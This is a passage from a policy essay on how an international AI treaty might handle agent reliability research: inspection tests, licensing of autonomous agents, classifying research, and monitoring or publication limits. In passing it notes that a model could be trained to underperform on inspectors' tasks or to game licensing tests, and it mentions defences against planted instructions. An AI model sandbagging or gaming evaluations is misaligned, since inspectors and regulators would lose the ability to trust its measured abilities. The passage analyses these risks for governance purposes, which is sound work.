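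One possible rule would restrict methods that raise the share of research tasks an agent finishes unaided by more than an agreed amount. OpenAI already estimates this share for its own staff. Inspectors could test a method by giving a model a fixed set of such tasks with and without it. If the starting success rate were 46%, they would need about 1,600 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points. A frontier developer could afford that, but many universities couldn't. A developer could also cheat by training its model to do badly on tasks that look like the inspectors'.

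The proposal would exempt nearly all the reliability experiments described earlier, because they used far too little computation. This exemption is also its main gap. MacAskill worries that other people could modify a permitted model until it had a prohibited ability, and reliability methods are a plausible way to do this. For example, better recovery from mistakes might turn an erratic research assistant into a useful one without another large training run. A treaty could close the gap by requiring tests of methods at any scale, but officials would then have to examine far more projects.

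The rule would also cover a lot of harmless work, though probably not work on refund agents. AI research is largely programming, so a method that makes agents more dependable at writing ordinary business software would often fail the test. Programming was also the main use of agents in Anthropic's sample, so a rule meant to be narrow could affect the largest market for them.

MacAskill also wants governments to encourage helpful abilities, such as forecasting and policy analysis, through grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments. Forecasters need good calibration, so a single agreement could subsidize some reliability research while restricting other kinds.

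### Licensing autonomy instead of research

A licensing rule would avoid classifying research. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, because people review a coding assistant's work before it takes effect, while an unattended agent's actions reach the customer unchecked. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into production, much as regulators certify aircraft. A law could require such scores for a licence.

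A licensing agency would decide based on tests and incident records. It could license agent B for the half of the tasks that B always solves and refuse agent A entirely. Developers would then have a reason to do the kinds of reliability research that other rules might restrict.

The evidence gets expensive when errors must be very rare. If an agent completes n independent tests without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

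$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The tests must also resemble real work. Rabanser and colleagues report that the American aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate that with test flights alone, so engineers also analyse how each part of an aircraft can fail, which they can't yet do for a neural network.

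Developers could train agents specifically to pass the licensing tests. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying agents too early. They consider reliability necessary but not sufficient for safe deployment. An agency that granted licences based on reliability alone would approve a dependable agent with bad goals. Strict requirements would also keep small firms from using harmless agents, unless the number of tests depended on how much damage an agent could do.

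The rule's most serious omission is work inside AI companies. A licence for commercial products wouldn't cover agents that a developer uses only for its own research, which is the use that most endangers a compute cap. The licence would have to cover internal use too, as the waiting period that Amodei proposes does. Even then, people could still invent more efficient training methods. Licensing could therefore replace limits on reliability research, but not limits on all research into algorithms.

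### The objection that research resists classification

Every rule except licensing requires someone to sort research projects. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo argues that this is a mistake. He holds that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and he gives three reasons why applying the words to research causes trouble.

The most important research tends to have effects in many fields, often unexpected ones. Darwin studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that govern all life. Ngo gives several examples from AI. Training from human feedback made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI on work they can't easily judge, can catch misbehaviour, but developers will probably also use it to produce better training data.

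Ngo also points out that safety researchers disagree about which effects are good. The harder they think alignment is, the more likely they are to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research is what he calls applications research, which improves performance in a narrow area and belongs in neither category.

These are good reasons not to classify whole fields in advance, but a regulator can classify a method after a small experiment. Guo and colleagues, for example, could test whether their training improved a model's mathematics instead of having to predict it. A small experiment would miss effects that appear only in larger models or when someone combines two methods, so officials would have to revise some decisions. Countries that have signed a treaty should also disagree less about which effects are good, since they have at least agreed on what they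 fear. MIRI's later draft already permits applications research.

Ngo still finds some use for categories. He suggests favouring research that tries to prevent rare, severe misbehaviour over research that improves average performance, and research into how models think over research into how they behave. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that mainstream AI research improves average performance while alignment research must limit the worst outcomes, so the 0.1% of cases that a model fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

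This distinction separates some reliability projects well. Reinforcement learning on long tasks mainly raises average success, while resistance to planted instructions concerns what a model does under attack. But the distinction can't serve as a boundary for an autonomy rule. Companies often keep their reviewers because of rare, severe failures, so the research that looks most like safety work by this standard may also do the most to enable unsupervised use.

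A commenter on Ngo's post accepts that much research will advance both safety and capabilities, but proposes a way to compare projects. Some methods work only if people can tolerate failures and fix them one by one. The commenter considers these methods clearly worse because they are often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. By that standard, training an agent to recover from its mistakes is a poor choice for a safety researcher, and it is also the reliability work most likely to speed up AI research.

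### Monitoring and limits on publication

Drafters who don't trust any of these classifications could allow reliability work but control who learns the results. A study of a related problem helps to show where that might matter. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas by the risks of working on them with a rival:

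| Area | Advancing AI worldwide | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Giving the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols, such as incident reporting | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared computing and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
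| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation best, though they don't rule out the other two areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* builds on the same idea, which it calls "areas of mutual interest".

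None of the four areas includes training a model to be more dependable. Yet Bucknall and colleagues recognise the problem, because they count a safety advance as risky if others could use it to increase a system's "suitability for deployment". Of the six reliability projects, only the benchmark clearly belongs to an area they rated. Even benchmarks carry some risk, since evaluators sometimes discover ways to improve a model's performance, such as telling it to think step by step.

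The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the devices didn't make a bomb more powerful. Resistance to planted instructions similarly makes an agent harder to hijack without making it more intelligent. The comparison is imperfect because agents that are harder to hijack will sell better, while the nuclear devices don't create demand for more warheads.

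The lightest form of control would be a written warning. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether a technique makes AI easier for malicious or irresponsible people to misuse. This would take researchers very little effort, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to go ahead. The Controlled class in MIRI's drafts is stricter, because officials could reclassify monitored work that turned out to be more powerful than expected.

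Secrecy would be stricter still. Scher and colleagues cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. Officials have applied it to hundreds of patents related to cryptography. Scher and colleagues also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and prohibited the most dangerous experiments. Asilomar is the more attractive model, but companies stand to earn far more from dependable agents than the biologists did from the experiments they gave up.

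Limits on publication are a poor fit for most reliability research. Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" takes one line of arithmetic, and several groups have already published versions of the method. A defence against planted instructions protects only the people who know about it. Secrecy makes more sense for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where success depends on many details and the effect on AI research could be large.

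Monitoring would also work better at the top AI companies than elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Inspectors could track how the companies' researchers use reliability methods, but not how everyone else does. The companies with the best models are also the ones most able to use dependable agents to speed up frontier research, so this gap is less serious than it seems.

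The most promising arrangement therefore combines two of the rules. Officials would test for gains in automating AI research at those companies, monitor borderline projects, and require licences for autonomous use, including inside the companies. Most other reliability research would stay unrestricted. This would be harder to administer than a single rule, and negotiators would still have to agree on how large a gain to allow.

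### The six projects under each rule

The table assumes that the measured-effect rule uses capability tests and the hardest tasks a system can do, and that the dangerous-ability rule applies to methods at any scale. "Free" means researchers need no permission.

| Project | Purpose | Measured effect | Autonomy | Dangerous ability | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | Exempt if meant to reduce harm | Allowed | Restricted | Probably allowed | Free; could help an agent earn a licence |
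| Separate confidence estimator | Exempt if meant to reduce harm | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed unless it lets AI researchers stop checking their agents | Free; could help an agent earn a licence |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Exempt | Allowed by the tests; the checklist counts against it | Restricted | Probably allowed | Free; could help an agent earn a licence |
| Voting scaffold | Depends on the stated aim | Restricted for tasks that split into easy steps | Restricted | Restricted if it works for AI research | Free; the licence would cover the whole system |
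| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Depends on the stated aim | Probably restricted | Restricted if agents then need fewer checks | Restricted if the gains extend to AI research | Free; a licence needed for autonomous use |
| Reliability benchmark | Exempt | Allowed | Restricted if good results lead to fewer checks | Allowed unless developers use it to train research agents | Free; could become part of the licensing test |
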